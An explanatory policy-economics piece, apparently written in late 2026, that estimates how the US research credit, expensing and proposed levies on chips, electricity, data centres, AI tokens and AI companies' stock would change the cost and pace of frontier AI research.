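# How responsive is frontier AI development to taxes, subsidies and costs?

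## What it costs to develop frontier AI, and how a tax or subsidy could reach it

A frontier AI developer is a company that trains AI models at or near the highest level of capability. The research institute Epoch AI estimates that the five with the most computing power at the end of 2025 were OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Anthropic and SpaceXAI. Computing power is the largest item in these companies' budgets. Governments already change its price, mostly downwards, through tax credits and deductions for research. Some people have proposed charges on chips, data centres or the text that models produce, which would raise it. How much these measures would change the pace or direction of frontier AI depends on what developers buy, how much of it is taxed or subsidised, and how much developers cut back or expand when the price changes.

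People who want to slow frontier AI development, or turn more of it towards safety, mostly worry that advanced systems could escape human control. In the summer of 2026, more than 1,000 employees of frontier developers signed an open letter asking the US government to back an international effort to build the tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. *How to pace the US frontier*, by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, proposes that developers reserve minimum shares of their computing power for outside customers and for published safety research. Opponents object that rivals, above all in China, would use the time to catch up. The AI Futures Project replies that slower American progress would leave Chinese companies less to copy or steal. Opponents also object that customers would wait longer for better models and that blunt measures would hold up harmless work. The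 Substack writer felipecalerof, who is unsure whether slowing down is ever desirable, gives an example in *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?*: a halt to data-centre building would also delay scientific systems such as AlphaFold. The essay also warns of overhang, the progress in chips and methods that builds up during a slowdown and allows a fast catch-up when it ends. Anthropic will slow down only if the whole industry does, according to the blogger Mowshowitz (2026) in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a close reading of the prospectus that the company filed before selling shares.

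### What the money buys

The main purchase is compute, meaning the processing done by AI chips and, by extension, the chips, data centres and power that supply it. A single chip costs tens of thousands of dollars, and demand still exceeds supply, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. Developers mostly rent compute from cloud companies such as Amazon, Google and Microsoft, whose rental price covers the chips, buildings, electricity and a profit margin. The other big cost is staff.

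Epoch AI has split the 2025 spending of three developers into these categories. The figures for Anthropic come from press reports, while those for MiniMax and Z.ai, two smaller Chinese companies, come from their stock-market filings.

| Millions of dollars (share of total) | Anthropic, 2025 | MiniMax, Jan–Sep 2025 | Z.ai, Jan–Jun 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research compute | 4,100 (42%) | 142 (45%) | 183 (59%) |
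| Compute for serving customers | 2,700 (28%) | 38 (12%) | 9 (3%) |
| Staff | 2,900 (30%), with other costs | 48 (15%) | 72 (23%) |
| Other | counted under staff | 86 (27%) | 48 (15%) |
| Total | 9,700 | 314 | 312 |

At all three, compute cost more than twice as much as staff.

Anthropic's accounts, now public, show how quickly the 2025 column went out of date. The company spent $8.945 billion on compute and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, against revenue of $16.286 billion, according to prospectus figures reported in EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026). In the third quarter alone it spent $9.863 billion, according to the research firm Sacra. That is more than in the previous six months, and more than double the $4.381 billion of the first nine months of 2025. Anthropic blamed a dip in its third-quarter margin mainly on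 $5 billion of short-term compute bought at higher prices, so it evidently chose to pay a premium rather than go without. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* estimates that compute spending is growing fourfold a year at Anthropic and threefold at OpenAI, which Epoch AI says has committed to about $50 billion of compute in 2026.

Much of Anthropic's future spending on compute is already under contract. Forlini (2026), in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*, counts $417 billion of deals that start in 2026 or 2027 and run for between one and 20 years, plus $125 billion to $150 billion for capacity that starts between 2028 and 2031. Mowshowitz gives a total of roughly $800 billion. The totals probably differ because they include different items. Forlini separately lists up to $120.5 billion of compute from SpaceX and $125.2 billion of lease payments for data centres that Anthropic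 is setting up with partners, and adding both to the smaller total gives $788 billion to $813 billion. On either count, if a levy (any compulsory charge, whether a tax, a fee or a tariff) took effect next year, Anthropic would already have committed to buying most of its compute.

The companies that build the data centres spend far more than the developers do. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) reported in April that the hyperscalers, the firms that run the largest data centres, would put nearly $700 billion into AI capital spending this year, some of it for leases and power contracts that will supply compute only later. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) counted $156.1 billion in quarterly spending at the start of 2026, up from $140.6 billion the quarter before. Frontier developers probably use less than half of the world's AI compute, according to another Epoch AI analysis, so a charge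 on every AI chip would fall mostly on other companies. It would reach frontier research only to the extent that cloud companies passed it on in their rental prices.

### Three uses of the same chips

A developer can use its compute for inference, which means running finished models for customers, for capability research, which makes models more powerful, or for safety research, which makes them less likely to cause harm and includes alignment, interpretability and testing. In *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, the economist Gan (2026) models a developer that gives 50 percent of its compute to capability research, 5 percent to safety research and 45 percent to inference.

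Gan assumed that split rather than measuring it, and the evidence for checking it is patchy. Estimates that Gan collects put research at about three quarters of OpenAI's compute spending in 2024 and about half in 2025, and at about 60 percent of Anthropic's in 2025. According to Anthropic's accounts, paying customers took at most 27 percent of its compute spending in the first half of 2026, which leaves at least $6.5 billion of the $8.945 billion total. That remainder covers free users and Anthropic's own day-to-day use of its models as well as research, so the research share could be well below 73 percent, though it could also be well above Gan's 55 percent.

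The share spent on safety is even less certain. Anthropic used best-effort labels to estimate that about 6 percent of its research compute went to safety in one week of 2026. Gan's split implies 9 percent (5 parts in 55), which looks a little high. The difficulty of separating out safety work is also a practical problem for any tax or credit. In its prospectus, which Gan quotes, Anthropic describes its compute as "a single, fungible pool" and assesses it "on a total basis rather than by individual workload". The same chip can serve a customer in the morning and run an experiment in the afternoon. A government that wanted to tax only capability research, or subsidise only safety research, would need accounts that the company does not routinely keep.

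The tax base, meaning what a levy is charged on, matters for the same reason. A levy on chips or electricity raises the cost of all three uses. A token tax, charged on the units of text or other data that a model processes for its users, falls on customers and does not tax research directly. It might free some chips for research if customers bought less, but it would also reduce the revenue that pays for research.

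Most spending on research compute goes to work other than the final training runs of released models. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, compared the cost of those runs with each developer's total spending on research compute. At OpenAI in 2024, the final runs cost about $500 million out of $5 billion, or 9.6 percent. The share was 12.3 percent at Z.ai and 22.6 percent at MiniMax, where a single family of video models accounts for much of the difference. The rest paid for experiments at various scales, synthetic training data, tests of ideas before large runs, and models the companies never released.

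The comparison covers only three companies, and its estimates have wide error bars. It also measures spending, and experiments keep chips less busy than final runs do, so final runs account for a somewhat larger share of the calculations than of the spending. Still, a charge on final runs alone would have missed about nine tenths of OpenAI's research compute in 2024.

### User cost and cost elasticity

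Economists summarize how taxes and subsidies affect research with one price, the user cost of research, which is what a unit of research costs the firm after taxes, deductions and credits. If a unit costs $100 on the market, a 10 percent tax credit lowers its user cost to $90, and a 10 percent levy raises it to $110. A deduction lowers the user cost less if the firm must wait years to claim it.

Most measures apply to only part of what goes into research. Suppose the $100 buys $70 of compute and $30 of researchers' time, and the government taxes only compute. A 10 percent tax adds $7, which raises the user cost by 7 percent. Those proportions are roughly realistic. In the Epoch AI figures above, research compute makes up 59 percent of combined spending on research compute and all staff at Anthropic, 72 percent at Z.ai and 75 percent at MiniMax. Compute's real share of research spending is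 probably higher, since not every employee does research and Anthropic's staff figure includes other costs.

The cost elasticity is the percentage by which a firm's research falls when its user cost rises 1 percent, given here as a positive number. With an elasticity of 0.5, a 7 percent rise in user cost cuts research by 3.5 percent. With an elasticity of 1, it cuts research by 7 percent. The firm's total bill, including the levy, then barely changes, because it does 7 percent less research at a price 7 percent higher. Anyone judging the levy by the developer's reported spending would therefore miss the fall in research.

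### From a tax to a date

To estimate the effect of a tax or subsidy on frontier AI, we need to know how much it changes the user cost of research, how much that cost changes research inputs (the compute and people a developer uses), and how much those inputs change when a given capability arrives.

If a developer spent $40 billion a year on compute, close to Anthropic's rate in the third quarter of 2026, and divided it in the proportions Gan uses, it would spend $20 billion on capability research, $2 billion on safety research and $18 billion on serving customers. If a tenth of its research compute went to final training runs, those would cost $2.2 billion.

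A 10 percent tax on compute would raise the user cost of research by 7 percent if cloud companies passed it on in full and compute made up 70 percent of the cost of research. With an elasticity of 0.5, which is a placeholder until the evidence on research spending comes in, capability research would fall by 3.5 percent, and spending on compute for it would fall by about $0.7 billion a year. If the pace of progress is proportional to the square root of research compute, as Gan assumes, it would drop by a little under 2 percent, and a capability that was a year away would arrive about a week late.

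The levy's effect shrank at each step, from 10 percent to 7, then 3.5, then under 2. Errors carry through in the same way. If the true elasticity were 1, the delay would be about two weeks. A compute bill that quadruples in a year grows by about 12 percent a month, so a 10 percent levy adds less to the bill than one month's growth. Gan points out that Anthropic grew unusually fast over this period. The levy would affect a slower-growing developer for longer.

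The same calculation applies to a credit for safety research, with the signs reversed. A credit of 10 percent of the full cost would lower the user cost of that research by 10 percent. With the same elasticity, the developer's safety compute would rise from $2 billion to $2.1 billion a year, an increase equal to half a percent of its spending on compute for capability research.

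## How much each tax or credit changes the cost of AI research

The United States already subsidizes AI research by letting companies claim a tax credit for research spending and deduct the cost from their taxable income immediately. Any new levy would apply alongside these subsidies. The Congressional Research Service's *The Federal Research and Development (R&D) Tax Credit* (2026) estimates that the credit is worth, on average, 8.2 percent of an extra dollar of research spending. A frontier AI developer may get much less, because the credit covers only some of the things developers buy and a company with no taxable profit has no tax bill for the credit to reduce.

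### From a 20 percent credit to an 8 percent discount

Companies choose between two versions of the credit, and both pay well below their headline rates on an additional dollar of research. The regular credit pays 20 percent of research spending above a base amount. The base must be at least half of the current year's spending, and about 98 percent of corporations are at that minimum. For them, an extra $100 of research raises the base by $50, and the credit pays 20 percent of the other $50, or $10.

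The alternative simplified credit pays 14 percent of spending above half of the company's average for the previous three years. An extra $100 of spending earns $14 now, but it also raises that threshold by $16.67 in each of the next three years, which reduces the credit by $2.33 a year. At the 6.82 percent interest rate that the Congressional Research Service uses, those reductions are worth $6.14 today, leaving a net gain of a little under $8. The 8.2 percent figure is an average of the two versions of the credit, weighted by how much research companies claim under each. It also accounts for the fact that usually only 65 percent of spending on outside contractors' research counts.

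A fast-growing developer gets a larger credit than this suggests. If its research spending quadrupled every year, its three-year average would be so far below its current spending that the alternative credit would equal about 13 percent of its qualifying spending. But it would still gain about $8 from spending another $100 on qualifying research, and that figure is the one that matters for how much research it chooses to do.

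A profitable company that pays corporate tax at 21 percent and spends $100 on research saves $21 if it deducts the whole $100 in the same year, which accountants call expensing. The research then costs $79 after tax. The company will later pay 21 percent tax on the income from the research too. In effect, the government pays 21 percent of the cost and takes 21 percent of the proceeds, so a project worth doing without the tax is still worth doing with it. This is why the Congressional Research Service treats expensing as equivalent to having no corporate tax.

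The credit, by contrast, is a subsidy. The company receives $8.20 and can deduct only the remaining $91.80, which saves it another $19.28. The research then costs $72.52 after tax, 8.2 percent less than the $79 it would cost without the credit.

The Congressional Research Service expresses the same subsidy as a yearly cost. Its user cost is the amount a dollar of accumulated research must earn in a year to be worth holding. Of that amount, 17.45 cents covers the value the research loses as it goes out of date, and the rest is the pre-tax return investors require. The agency's marginal effective tax rate is the share of that return that goes to tax, so a negative rate means a net subsidy.

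| Tax treatment | User cost per dollar of research, per year | Marginal effective tax rate |
|---|---|---|
| Full tax, no special treatment | 26.03 cents | 27.2% |
| With expensing | 24.23 cents | 7.8% |
| With expensing and the credit | 22.15 cents | −30.3% |
| With expensing, the credit and some debt | 21.17 cents | −47.2% |

On these figures, the credit lowers the user cost by 8.6 percent compared with expensing alone. The figures are slightly inconsistent, because a tax rate of minus 30.3 percent implies a user cost of about 22.25 cents, which is 8.2 percent lower. The difference is too small to matter, and the calculations below use 8.2 percent.

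The marginal effective tax rate of minus 30.3 percent looks more dramatic than the 8.2 percent fall in user cost because it leaves out depreciation. With the credit, research that earns 4.8 cents on the dollar before tax gives investors about 6.25 cents, and the extra 1.45 cents is 30 percent of 4.8. If AI research lost half its value every year, which is possible when methods change so quickly, the same credit would produce a marginal effective tax rate of about minus 190 percent, but the user cost would still fall by 8.2 percent. The user cost is therefore a better guide than the tax rate to how much research a developer will do.

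The last row of the table adds the deduction for interest, assuming companies borrow about a third of the money. According to Brookings' *The tax code already has an AI policy*, the same deduction subsidizes borrowing to build AI data centres and also raises financial risks.

Starting in 2022, companies could no longer expense their research and had to amortize it, spreading the deductions over five years. The law that imposed this rule also stopped reducing the deduction by the amount of the credit, perhaps by accident, which offset 44 percent of the loss. Congress restored both expensing and the reduction in its 2025 tax law. The Congressional Research Service estimates that these changes lowered the user cost of research by 2.5 percent for a company that borrows part of the money.

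The 2025 law also lets companies deduct earlier research costs that they had not yet written off. Some feared that these catch-up deductions would trigger the corporate alternative minimum tax, and the Treasury issued a notice in February 2026 to ease the problem, according to Bloomberg Tax's *Treasury Addresses How R&D Move, Corporate Book Tax Interact* (2026). The deductions give companies cash, but they don't lower the cost of new experiments because they apply to research that is already finished.

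### Which AI costs earn the credit

Section 41 of the U.S. Code (2018) allows the research credit for researchers' wages, for supplies, and for payments to someone else "for the right to use computers" in research. Companies cannot claim it for their own buildings or equipment, which rules out purchased chips. The Congressional Research Service includes rent and electricity among the qualifying costs in its main text but excludes them in its appendix, which is closer to the wording of the statute. It cites one estimate that the excluded costs make up between a quarter and a half of business research spending. Wages accounted for 70 percent of the qualifying costs in 2014, the latest year with data.

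To qualify, the work itself must also involve experiments aimed at a new or improved product or process, take place in the United States, and come before commercial production begins. Training runs and experiments would normally qualify, but serving a finished model to customers would not.

Whether AI developers can claim the credit for renting chips depends on what counts as paying for the right to use a computer. Companies could claim for renting any kind of equipment until 1986, when Congress limited this part of the credit to computers, which it kept because small businesses could not afford to buy them. The Treasury added three conditions in 1989 and has not revised them since, according to *R&D credits and the computer rental rules time forgot*, an article by KPMG accountants in The Tax Adviser. Someone other than the taxpayer must own and operate the computer, it must be off the taxpayer's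 premises, and the taxpayer must not be its "primary user".

A developer that buys a few hours on a shared cloud service should pass the primary-user test. But frontier developers usually reserve whole clusters of chips for months or years, which could make them the primary user of every machine. Nobody has defined "primary user" for this credit. The KPMG paper suggests that it might mean using a computer more than half of the time, but cloud customers often cannot tell which servers they are on or who else uses them. The data centres that Anthropic is setting up with partners may also fail the credit's other conditions, depending on who owns and runs the machines.

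In June 2026 OpenAI asked the Treasury to modernize the R&D credit rule meant to stop companies from moving their own computers off-site and renting them back to claim the credit. The law professor Andrew Leahey supports the request in Bloomberg Tax's *OpenAI's Call for Modernized R&D Credit Rule Makes Perfect Sense* (2026). Leahey argues that a customer who reserves cloud capacity for security or speed is doing something different, and wants the Treasury to presume the arrangement is genuine if the cloud company owns, runs and maintains the equipment and keeps it off the customer's premises. The presumption would no longer apply if, for example, the customer bore the risk of the hardware losing value. The argument is reasonable as tax policy, but Leahey does not consider whether the public should want frontier AI research to become cheaper.

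The developer in the running example spends $22 billion a year on research compute. If all of it qualified for the credit and the developer could use the credit in full, it would save about $1.8 billion a year. For a unit of research made up of $70 of compute and $30 of staff time, a credit on wages alone lowers the cost by about 2.5 percent, while a credit on both lowers it by 8.2 percent. The Treasury could therefore cut the cost of frontier research by almost 6 percent by changing one regulation to cover compute, which would cancel most of the effect of a 10 percent tax on compute.

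### Chips, servers and the companies that own them

Companies that buy chips cannot claim the research credit for the purchase, but they can deduct the full price in the first year. The 2025 law made this deduction permanent for property that a company acquired and put into service after 19 January 2025, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Recommendations for 2026-2027 Priority Guidance Plan* (2026). The deduction covers most equipment, including training clusters.

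Expensing helps companies by giving them the tax savings sooner. If a company had to deduct $100 of chips at $20 a year for five years, starting immediately, the deductions would be worth $88 today at an interest rate of 6.82 percent. They would save $18.50 of tax instead of $21, raising the after-tax cost of the chips from $79 to $81.50, or about 3 percent. Expensing is worth less than half as much as the research credit for each dollar it covers, but it covers a much larger share of AI spending. Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft buy enormous numbers of chips and can deduct the full price immediately, whether they use the chips for research or for serving customers.

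A developer that rents compute gets some of this benefit indirectly, because its cloud company takes the deduction and, if competition is strong enough, charges less. Suppose that of every $100 a developer pays for compute, roughly $50 covers chips and servers, $10 covers electricity and $40 covers buildings, networks, staff and the cloud company's profit, though real contracts will differ. Ending expensing for chips and servers would then add about $1.60 to the $100.

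In late 2025 OpenAI asked the White House to work with Congress on a much larger subsidy, which would extend a 35 percent tax credit for chip manufacturing to AI data centres, server producers and parts of the electricity grid (Bloomberg Tax, *OpenAI Asks US to Expand Chips Tax Credit to AI Data Centers*, 2025). If the credit covered chips and servers and cloud companies passed it on in full, $100 of compute would cost $82.50. Of the levies Congress is considering, none with a published rate would raise the price by nearly as much.

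### Developers without profits

A tax credit is worth most to a company that owes tax. According to *34 Ways to Tax AI* (Ramzanali, 2026), OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI (now part of SpaceX) do not make a profit and so pay no federal corporate income tax. They can carry their deductions and credits forward to later years, but a credit used years later is worth less, and one that expires is worth nothing.

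Economists on the staff of Congress's Joint Committee on Taxation have measured this loss using confidential tax returns. In *Estimating the Present Value of R&D Tax Benefits in the United States*, Pecoraro, Hoffman and colleagues (2026) tracked when companies used the research deductions and credits they earned from 2012 to 2016, and projected when they would use any that remained at the end of the data in 2017. The average firm earned 41 cents of tax benefits for each dollar of research, which were worth 36 cents after allowing for delay. The benefits were worth 27 cents to firms that made a loss in the year they did the research, and 23 cents to young, small firms that made a loss.

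These figures overstate the benefit to an AI company today, because the corporate tax rate has since fallen from 35 to 21 percent. At the old rate, the deduction provided about 35 of the 41 cents. At the current rate, the nominal benefit is about 27 cents. If delay reduces the benefit to loss-making firms by the same proportion as before, they would now get about 18 cents.

Much of the delay comes from the order in which companies must use old tax benefits. When a company becomes profitable, it must first use up its old losses, starting with the oldest. It owes no tax for credits to reduce until those losses are gone, and it must then use old credits before new ones. Credits can also cancel only about 75 percent of a company's tax bill. Pecoraro and colleagues compare two imaginary companies that both spend $25 on research in a loss-making year and earn $10.25 of benefits on paper. The company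 that started that year with $10 of old losses uses all its benefits by the end of the next year, and they are worth $10.12. The other started with $60 of old losses. It makes just as much money in the second year but cannot use any of the benefits it carried forward.

Real companies often wait much longer. Firms that carried forward both deductions and credits from their research used only about 10 percent of the credits within five years, and will probably use only about 20 percent before they expire after 20 years. The sample included only companies that were present in every year from 2010 to 2017, which were older and more profitable than average, so companies overall probably use a smaller share. Successful AI developers might use more, since their revenue is growing very fast. But the more a developer loses before it becomes profitable, the longer it has to wait to use its later credits.

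Delay weakens the incentive less than the fall from 36 cents to 27 might suggest. The economists calculate that loss-making firms paid on average 24 percent more for research, after tax, than if they had received every benefit at once. But they note that a company with large unused losses also pays no tax for a while on what its new research earns, which offsets part of the cost. A developer that expects to make losses for years more or less loses the value of the deduction but also more or less avoids the tax on future income, so its only certain loss is the credit.

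An $8.20 credit that a developer can't use for five years is worth $6.70 today at the roughly 4 percent interest rate that Pecoraro and colleagues use, or about $4.10 if the company's investors expect a return of 15 percent a year. So $100 of qualifying research costs $91.80 for a developer with plenty of taxable profit, between $93 and $96 for one that will start paying tax in five years, and close to $100 for one whose credits will probably expire.

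Google and Meta are better off here than OpenAI and Anthropic, though perhaps not by the full $8.20. Ramzanali, using figures from the Institute on Taxation and Economic Policy, puts Google's 2025 effective federal tax rate at 7.9 percent and Meta's at 3.6 percent. Deducting huge chip purchases shrinks the tax bill that a company can offset with research credits, so the company may reach the 75 percent limit.

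Congress could remove the disadvantage by making the credit refundable, paying companies in cash for any credit they cannot use. Pecoraro and colleagues estimate that for every $12 billion of credits earned in a year, refunds would cost about $3.3 billion more over ten years, with 97 percent of the extra money going to large firms. Supporters of refunds usually have small start-ups in mind, but refunds would also lower research costs for frontier AI companies, some of the best-funded in the world, unless Congress limited refunds to firms below a certain size, as the United Kingdom and Canada have done.

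### Taxes on chips, electricity and data centres

Most AI taxes that politicians have proposed are meant to raise money or to compensate workers and communities. None of the federal bills described here is law, and none targets research specifically, as a progressive tax on research compute would. Ramzanali groups 34 possible taxes by who would pay them, from data-centre operators to employers. The effect on research costs depends less on who pays than on whether the tax raises the price of compute, takes a share of developers' sales, or takes a share of the company.

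A tariff on chips raises the price of compute most directly. On the split above, $50 of every $100 goes on chips and servers, so a 10 percent tariff would add $5 to the cost of compute and a 25 percent tariff would add $12.50. Costs would rise gradually, because the tariff would not apply to chips already in data centres and developers have long contracts for much of the compute they will use. An export fee instead raises costs for developers abroad, because the exporter or its foreign customer pays it. American developers would pay the same, or slightly less if chip makers sold more at home.

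An electricity tax has much less effect, because electricity is a small part of the cost of compute. A 10 percent tax would add about $1 to every $100 spent on compute, and a 50 percent tax would add about $5. State legislators, including those in Virginia, which has more data centres than any other state, have strong local reasons to tax data centres' electricity, such as the cost of new power lines. Members of Congress have also floated an excise tax on the energy that data centres use, according to Roll Call's *Artificial intelligence becomes ripe target for taxes* (2026). These taxes could raise a good deal of money while barely changing the pace of research, though they could also lead companies to build elsewhere.

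A tax on everything a data centre earns would raise the cost of compute almost in proportion. If operators passed on a 10 percent tax in full, $100 of compute would cost about $111, because the tax would apply to the higher price as well. Senator Ron Wyden has proposed such a tax without stating a rate. According to the Tax Foundation, a think tank, it would exempt company IT departments, small data centres and, except for the largest operators, data centres built before 2024. Data-centre users with large assets and expenses would also face a minimum tax meant to stop avoidance. Senator Mark Warner's *A Framework for America's AI Future* (2026) sets out a separate proposal, the Data Center Tax Accountability and Disclosure Act. The Tax Foundation objects that the act does not explain how to calculate its 20 percent AI threshold.

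The wording of such a tax could favour some developers over others. Ramzanali's list includes a tax on cloud computing, which would fall on the compute that OpenAI and Anthropic rent. Unless the tax also covered companies' use of their own data centres, Google and Meta would not pay it on most of their research. Any measure that raises costs only for companies that rent compute will shift some research to companies that own data centres.

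### Taxes on what developers sell

Representative Greg Casar's token tax would affect research less directly. Casar proposed it in the AI Tax and Work Protection Act, H.R. 10044, which he introduced on 6 August 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *AI Tax and Work Protection Act (HB 10044) was introduced* (2026). Representatives Valerie Foushee and Sara Jacobs co-sponsored the bill, and the House referred it to two committees. Osmonbekov (2026) reported in *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs* that the tax would fund jobs in housing construction, infrastructure, child care and elder care if AI caused mass unemployment.

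According to PolicyRisk, a service that summarizes bills, the tax would be the larger of two amounts. One is 2 percent of the market value of the tokens a company's models process. The other is 3 percent of what customers pay for AI services, plus certain dealings between related companies. Both percentages would rise if unemployment, counting people who have given up looking for work, went above 5 percent. The tax would start a year after the bill became law.

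For a company that charges for nearly everything, the 3 percent calculation would give the larger amount. The 2 percent calculation would give the larger amount once the company's free tokens were worth more than half as much as the tokens it sold, which could easily happen at a developer with hundreds of millions of free users. Developers now also use their own models to write code and run experiments. If the tax counted those tokens, it would raise the cost of that work by up to 2 percent, but only at companies paying on the 2 percent basis.

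Leaving internal use aside, the 3 percent tax would not change the price of an hour of research compute, but it would reduce what the research earns. A better model would still attract more customers, but the developer would keep only 97 cents of each dollar those customers paid. If the developer could not raise prices and the tax were permanent, its incentive to do research would fall by about as much as if user cost rose 3 percent. With the placeholder elasticity of 0.5, research would fall by about 1.5 percent.

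Losing cash could affect a developer more if it had trouble raising money. In the first half of 2026 Anthropic's revenue was about 1.8 times its spending on compute. At the same ratio, a developer that spent $40 billion a year on compute would have revenue of about $73 billion, and a 3 percent tax on revenue would take $2.2 billion. In the extreme case, where the developer could not pass any of the tax on to customers or borrow to pay it, and covered the full amount by cutting research compute, that compute would fall by 10 percent. Investors have been eager to fund these companies, so the true effect is probably closer to 1.5 percent.

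Senator Mark Kelly's Make AI Work for Americans Act, which he introduced on 24 September 2026 without co-sponsors, would also tax AI output, but with an odd measure: AI use "based on generated data". Roll Call's *Tech taxes would drive Kelly's labor-focused 'AI Horizon Fund'* (2026) reports that the largest technology companies would pay this tax, along with taxes on their digital advertising revenue and excess profits. The money would go to a fund for worker programmes and higher unemployment benefits, which would start with $30 billion from the Treasury and repay it later. The article gives no tax rates, and Kelly's office did not immediately tell Roll Call how much the taxes would raise.

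Leahey (2026) points out that the bill would tax "computational processing" but define one unit as 10 kilobytes of binary data. Data volume is a poor measure of computing. Ten kilobytes holds about 1,700 words of plain text, so a one-megabyte picture would count for as much as 170,000 words. A model might run for an hour on a hard problem and return a one-line answer, which would add almost nothing to the tax. Most experiments produce few files that anyone would call output, so the tax would mostly miss research. The exception would be a developer that generated large amounts of synthetic training data, if the final rules counted data made for its own use.

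Kelly's advertising tax would matter most to Google and Meta, which earn much of their money from advertising. It would reduce their available cash without changing the cost of research. The tax on excess profits might encourage research for a while if companies could deduct research spending before calculating those profits, because each extra dollar spent on research would reduce the new tax they owe.

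Several other proposals on Ramzanali's list, including taxes on robots and layoffs, would fall on employers who use AI rather than on its developers, so they would affect research only if employers bought less AI. A higher corporate income tax would have little effect on the cost of research as long as companies could still expense research, because the deduction would rise in value with the tax.

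### A one-time levy paid in stock

Senator Bernie Sanders's American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act, S. 4825, would impose a one-time tax, paid in stock, on every AI company with yearly sales above $200 million. The government would end up owning 50 percent of each company, and the dividends would go to taxpayers and to public services such as education and health care. Sanders introduced the bill on 18 June 2026, and it went to the Senate Finance Committee the same day, according to FastDemocracy's *S 4825* (2026). Roll Call reported in September that the bill had no co-sponsors.

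This levy is vast, but if it truly happens only once, it doesn't change the cost of chips, staff and electricity for the next experiment. Suppose an experiment costs $1 million and should bring in $1.5 million. Before the levy, the company would run it because it would gain $500,000. After the levy, the government owns half the company, so it bears half the cost and receives half the income. The private shareholders put in $500,000 and get back $750,000. They gain half as much on half the investment, so the experiment is still worth running.

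That reasoning holds only if the company pays the tax just once. But Senator Sanders' *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* appears to also tax shares that a company issues later, including shares it gives to staff as pay. This would matter a great deal to developers that raise money by selling shares.

Suppose the government owns half of a company worth $100 billion, and the company wants to raise $10 billion from new investors to pay for research. If it only sells new shares, the government's stake shrinks like everyone else's, and the existing private shareholders gain if the research is worth more than $10 billion. If it must also give the government a new share for each one it sells, the government keeps half of the company without contributing anything. The new investors' $10 billion stake then comes entirely out of the private half, so the existing private shareholders gain only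 if the research is worth more than $20 billion. For research paid for by selling shares, the levy would have the same effect as doubling the cost.

Research funded from revenue or borrowing would escape this effect, so developers would have a strong reason to borrow. Paying engineers in shares would also cost the existing private shareholders twice as much as it would if the government's stake shrank too. Even without the rule on new shares, investors might hold back if they feared that Congress would repeat the levy.

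Sanders's plan would give the government voting shares in the companies, and those votes might affect research more than the tax would. An owner with half the votes could press a developer to slow capability research or spend more on safety without changing any prices.

### The effect on 100 dollars of research compute

The figures below apply to a developer that would pay $100 for research compute with expensing and no research credit. They assume the same $50 for chips and servers and $10 for electricity as before, and that cloud companies pass on every tax and subsidy in full. Where a measure has no stated rate, the table uses 10 percent so that readers can scale the result.

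| Measure | Status in late 2026 | Cost of $100 of research compute |
|---|---|---|
| Research credit, for rented compute that meets the 1989 conditions | In force | $91.80 with enough taxable profit; $93 to $96 if the developer first owes tax in five years |
| Research credit, for compute that fails the conditions | In force | $100 |
| Ending expensing for chips and servers | Hypothetical; expensing is permanent | $101.60 |
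| 35% credit on chips and servers | OpenAI's request | $82.50 |
| Chip tariff of 10% | Illustrative rate | $105 |
| Chip export fee | Illustrative | $100 or slightly less in the United States; more abroad |
| Electricity tax of 10% | Illustrative rate | $101 |
| Wyden's tax on data-centre receipts, at 10% | Proposed, no rate stated | About $111 |
| Casar's token tax | Bill in committee | $100, but the developer keeps up to 3% less of its revenue |
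| Kelly's tax on AI output | Bill introduced | $100, unless the tax counts synthetic training data |
| Sanders's stock levy | Bill in committee | $100 if revenue or debt pays for it; up to $200 if new shares do |

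## What studies of research tax credits found

The running example's delay of about a week from a 10 percent levy assumes a placeholder elasticity of 0.5. Economists have estimated the elasticity many times, mostly from how firms responded when a government introduced or changed a research tax credit. Their estimates range from about zero to more than 4. With an elasticity of 4, the same levy would cut research by about a quarter.

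Much of the disagreement comes from economists studying different firms. Small firms respond strongly to credits. The widest comparison so far, *How effective are R&D tax incentives?* (Appelt, Bajgar and colleagues, 2025), found that large firms that already do a lot of research hardly respond at all. These firms are the closest match in the data to a frontier AI developer. A good deal of earlier work found stronger responses.

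### The older consensus of about 1

For a long time, the standard estimate of the elasticity of research with respect to its user cost was 1. Fornaro (2026) reports in *The impact of R&D policies* that the economists Bronwyn Hall and John Van Reenen reviewed the evidence in 2000 and put the elasticity near 1, though they found the studies hard to compare and noted that credits take time to work. The Congressional Research Service also cites an elasticity of 1 from earlier studies. It estimates that the American credit lowers the user cost of research by 8.6 percent, and multiplying the two gives 8.6 percent more research.

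Some of the early evidence came from the published accounts of listed American companies. Hall (1993) studied about 1,000 manufacturers from 1980 to 1991 and estimated elasticities of 1.0 to 1.5. James Hines (1993) estimated 1.2 to 1.6 for 116 American multinationals between 1984 and 1989, in one of the few studies to look at big American companies separately. Both sets of estimates appear in a table compiled by Rao and Simcoe (2026) in *Tax Incentives for Research and Development*. The research spending in published accounts includes some that earns no credit, so the accounts are an imprecise measure of both what firms spent and the credit they faced.

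### When the rules changed for only some firms

Comparing firms' credit rates with their research spending can also mislead. Suppose a country pays a 20 percent credit on only the first $100 of research. Firms that spend $50 would get 20 percent on their next dollar and firms that spend $500 would get nothing, so a simple comparison would make the credit appear to reduce research. Rao and Simcoe give a version of this example and describe two solutions. Economists can apply each year's tax rules to a fixed level of spending, so that only the law can change the credit rate, or they can find a rule that treats two similar groups of firms differently and compare the groups.

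In a 2016 study, Nirupama Rao used US corporate tax returns from 1981 to 1991, the credit's first decade, to estimate an elasticity of 2.0, twice the old consensus. She found $1.80 of extra research for each dollar of tax the government gave up. Her elasticity estimate is the best known for the United States, but it counts every firm equally, as Appelt and colleagues point out, and most firms in the sample were small.

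A 2008 change in British tax rules provided a cleaner experiment. Britain already gave small and medium-sized companies a bigger tax deduction for research than large ones, and that year it raised the size limit, so some companies that had counted as large qualified for the bigger deduction. It also raised the extra deduction from 50 to 75 percent of research spending for smaller companies, but only from 25 to 30 percent for large ones.

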